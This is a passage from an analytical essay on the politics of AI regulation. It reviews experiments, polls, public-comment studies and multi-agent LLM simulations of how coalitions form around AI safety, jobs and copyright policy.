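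Study 3 found no significant effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms, but its figures imply that the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A drop as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the result as support for a general rule that concerns about AI reinforce one another. It advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are false unless specific evidence supports them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants answered right after reading five headlines, which tells us little about the effect of months of news coverage.

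### Why legislatures may be different

A participant in these experiments could rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but a committee chair with one free afternoon before the recess has to choose which hearing to hold. Baumgartner and Jones's argument about limited attention applies mostly to institutions like that committee, so an experiment on individuals cannot refute it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

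There is little direct evidence about institutions. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that American states' AI committees had published. The committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and without specifics. This suggests that enthusiasm for AI limited these committees' attention to any given risk more than concern about other risks did. But the reports describe one moment in each state, so they cannot show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another.

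The reverse question, whether stories about copyright or jobs reduce concern about severe risks, matters more to anyone who wants frontier-safety law. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Hoes and Gilardi came close, because the people in their study who read about immediate harms also rated existential ones. Their paper plots those ratings but doesn't estimate the effect. They have released their data, so someone else could calculate it, but the result would apply to immediate harms in general, not copyright in particular.

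Of the four effects, public opinion bears most directly on the votes and time left for safety law, so the most useful result would be a measurement of legislators' time. Researchers could take an event that suddenly drew attention to one AI dispute, such as a child's death linked to a chatbot, and count the hours state committees spent on frontier safety before and after it. They could then compare states where the event received heavy coverage with states where it received little. Fewer hours on frontier safety in states with heavy coverage would be good evidence of distortion, while more hours would suggest that one AI dispute helps open the agenda for others.

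### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people what they wanted from AI rules rather than what they feared. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between two hypothetical proposals nine times. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international).

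A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of features that a question such as "Do you support government safety rules?" mixes together. If someone prefers a government proposal for safety to a company proposal for innovation, we can't tell from that one choice whether the purpose or the author mattered. But the features varied at random across roughly 256,000 proposals, so those for safety were just as likely as those for innovation to come from a government or to apply internationally. The other features therefore cancel out, and the average difference between the two groups must be due to their purpose.

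Respondents chose safety proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals 44 per cent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Proposals written by governments and proposals for international rules each had an advantage of only about 3 points. These averages understate people's preferences a little, because in about three pairs out of seven both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, respondents chose safety an estimated 60 per cent of the time.

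That preference is clear but not strong. Respondents also chose the proposal shown first 56 per cent of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as its purpose. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the results. Nearly two-fifths of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them.

Ideology made no difference to which kind of rule people preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to be keener on government rules. This is the most encouraging result for left-right coalitions. Social position mattered more. Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and most legislators come from that group.

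"Safety" had a broad meaning in this experiment because the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. A respondent could have been thinking of unfair dismissal, and California's No Robo Bosses Act would satisfy that preference without anyone testing a frontier model. Respondents also didn't have to accept anything they disliked. A more relevant conjoint experiment would use the provisions that Congress has been trading. It could randomly vary whether a bill included model testing, likeness rights, child-safety duties and preemption. The results would show which voters would accept preemption and what they would want in return, which would directly test the assumptions behind the three-bloc example.

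### What moves people and what they will accept

Campaigners have tested messages to see which risks make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends talking about everyday harms because this can create political demand for broader AI rules. Its publisher's summary, *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, describes a test on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The summary suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine.

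This strategy is weakest at the step from concern to policy. A message test can show that a parent is alarmed about chatbots, but the parent might be satisfied with an age limit and leave the coalition. Schattschneider's warning about lesser interests in a coalition applies here, because the law will probably follow the concern that led people to join.

Polls on specific rules seem to show the opposite. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate support because some people agree with almost anything. Even so, the poll does not really conflict with the message test, because mobilising takes more than agreement, such as giving up an evening or changing a vote. Many people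 will probably accept strict rules on frontier models without ever asking for them.

Support for oversight also varied with the wording of the institute's questions, from 78 per cent down to 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models. That description is among the closest in the poll's results to safety-relevant policy. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of framing, because a question about national-security testing also proposes a particular kind of oversight.

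Jobs may be a good campaign issue but a poor one for uniting left and right. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the two parties were only five points apart on the off switch. The questions differ too much to compare exactly, but the contrast between the gaps is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a theme for both parties.

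A message can also combine several concerns. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the attack on Hugging Face and ending with future catastrophes. The firm reported that this worked with all four groups. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond similarly, and the attack was recent news at the time. But the result suggests that campaigners do not have to leave out severe risks.

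Developers and their allies can use framing too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those participants became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Opposition to data centres could therefore weaken if companies persuaded people that AI helps to cut pollution.

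### Whether it matters who endorses a rule

Organisers of unlikely coalitions assume that people will take more notice when usual opponents agree. There is little evidence for this in AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men endorsed different things, so voters may have been reacting to the words rather than the speaker.

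A proper test would give everyone the same description of a bill and vary only the supporters named. Some people would read that a teachers' union backed it, others that a conservative parents' group did, and others that both did. If the joint endorsement persuaded more people than either one alone, the alliance itself would be adding to the bill's appeal. The experiment would be easy to run, but oddly, campaigns with tens of millions of dollars have not published one.

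Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments on other subjects, in which people followed their own party's position on a policy significantly less after learning that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party. If the same is true of advocacy groups, reports that AI safety organisations helped to set up Humans First could reduce its influence with voters, however sincere its members are. Reports about the industry's super PACs should similarly hurt the candidates they support. Nobody has yet shown that the result applies to coalitions as well as parties.

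### The comments that researchers left out

Public comments come from people and organisations that made some effort to submit them, while opinion surveys also reach people who may never act on their views. American agencies generally have to consider these comments before issuing a final rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They analysed 2,664 of them, using a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

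In the table, which compares comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
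| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities also cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These results count against the fear that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in written comments. However, companies have other ways to reach officials, and their trade associations cited laws and government documents far more often than the companies did.

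Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options for policymakers. That seems too generous, because a campaign group can cite 50 sources in support of a single policy. They acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment favoured. They also could not measure whether the citations influenced any regulator.

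Their exclusions matter more for the study of coalitions. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and nearly all the rest were form letters. They also removed longer comments that were nearly identical. These exclusions were sensible for a study of citations, since short letters rarely contain any, and earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

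But a proxy dispute would be most visible in those letters. Tran and colleagues print two near-duplicates as an example of what they removed, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in the entertainment industry. Both writers object to OpenAI's and Google's requests for exceptions to copyright law and argue that AI threatens American livelihoods. They were using a copyright question to defend jobs and small businesses. Researchers who kept such letters could trace which organisations wrote the templates and whether the same people also commented on frontier safety.

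Mass comments may also carry more weight in some places than in American rulemaking. British ministers dropped their preferred copyright option after a consultation in which many replies used templates, although they had other reasons too. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, finds that the mix of respondents depended partly on how each government asked for views. In Australia, individuals sent 36 per cent of the replies, more than companies did. The mix of comments therefore depends on how a government publicises a consultation as well as how interested the public is.

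### Simulated coalitions

Some researchers use language models to simulate policy disputes, because they can't rerun a session of Congress without a particular alliance. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. In part of the test, AI agents play companies, agencies and governments, message each other and propose joint actions.

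The agents were poor at forming unlikely coalitions on their own. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese participants. When the instructions asked them to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions included one. The number of unlikely coalitions therefore depended heavily on the prompt, which makes the simulation a bad guide to how often they form in reality.

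Even when the agents picked plausible partners, they could get the relationship wrong. Agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed partnering with the other on a national programme to give researchers computing power. The real companies both contributed to the programme, but separately, along with several others. This error would matter in a study of AI politics, because organisations often support the same measure without any agreement between them, as Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists did.

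Le and colleagues also tested whether the agents could persuade one another. They replayed 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a partner's proposal, each from the same starting point. The agent took the suggested action 6 per cent of the time without the proposal, 36 per cent with the partner's full argument, and 41 per cent when the prompt only listed the action as an option. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, so the argument seems to have added nothing.

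Real politicians also overlook options until somebody suggests them, but they care about the terms too, as Senator Blackburn's bargaining over preemption showed. In three longer simulations of the chip controls, no agent changed its stated position in ten rounds of messages. Le and colleagues had no systematic record of real coalitions to score their agents against. Witness lists and joint letters on AI bills could provide one. It would be useful to test first whether the agents could predict which signatories stayed together for the next bill.
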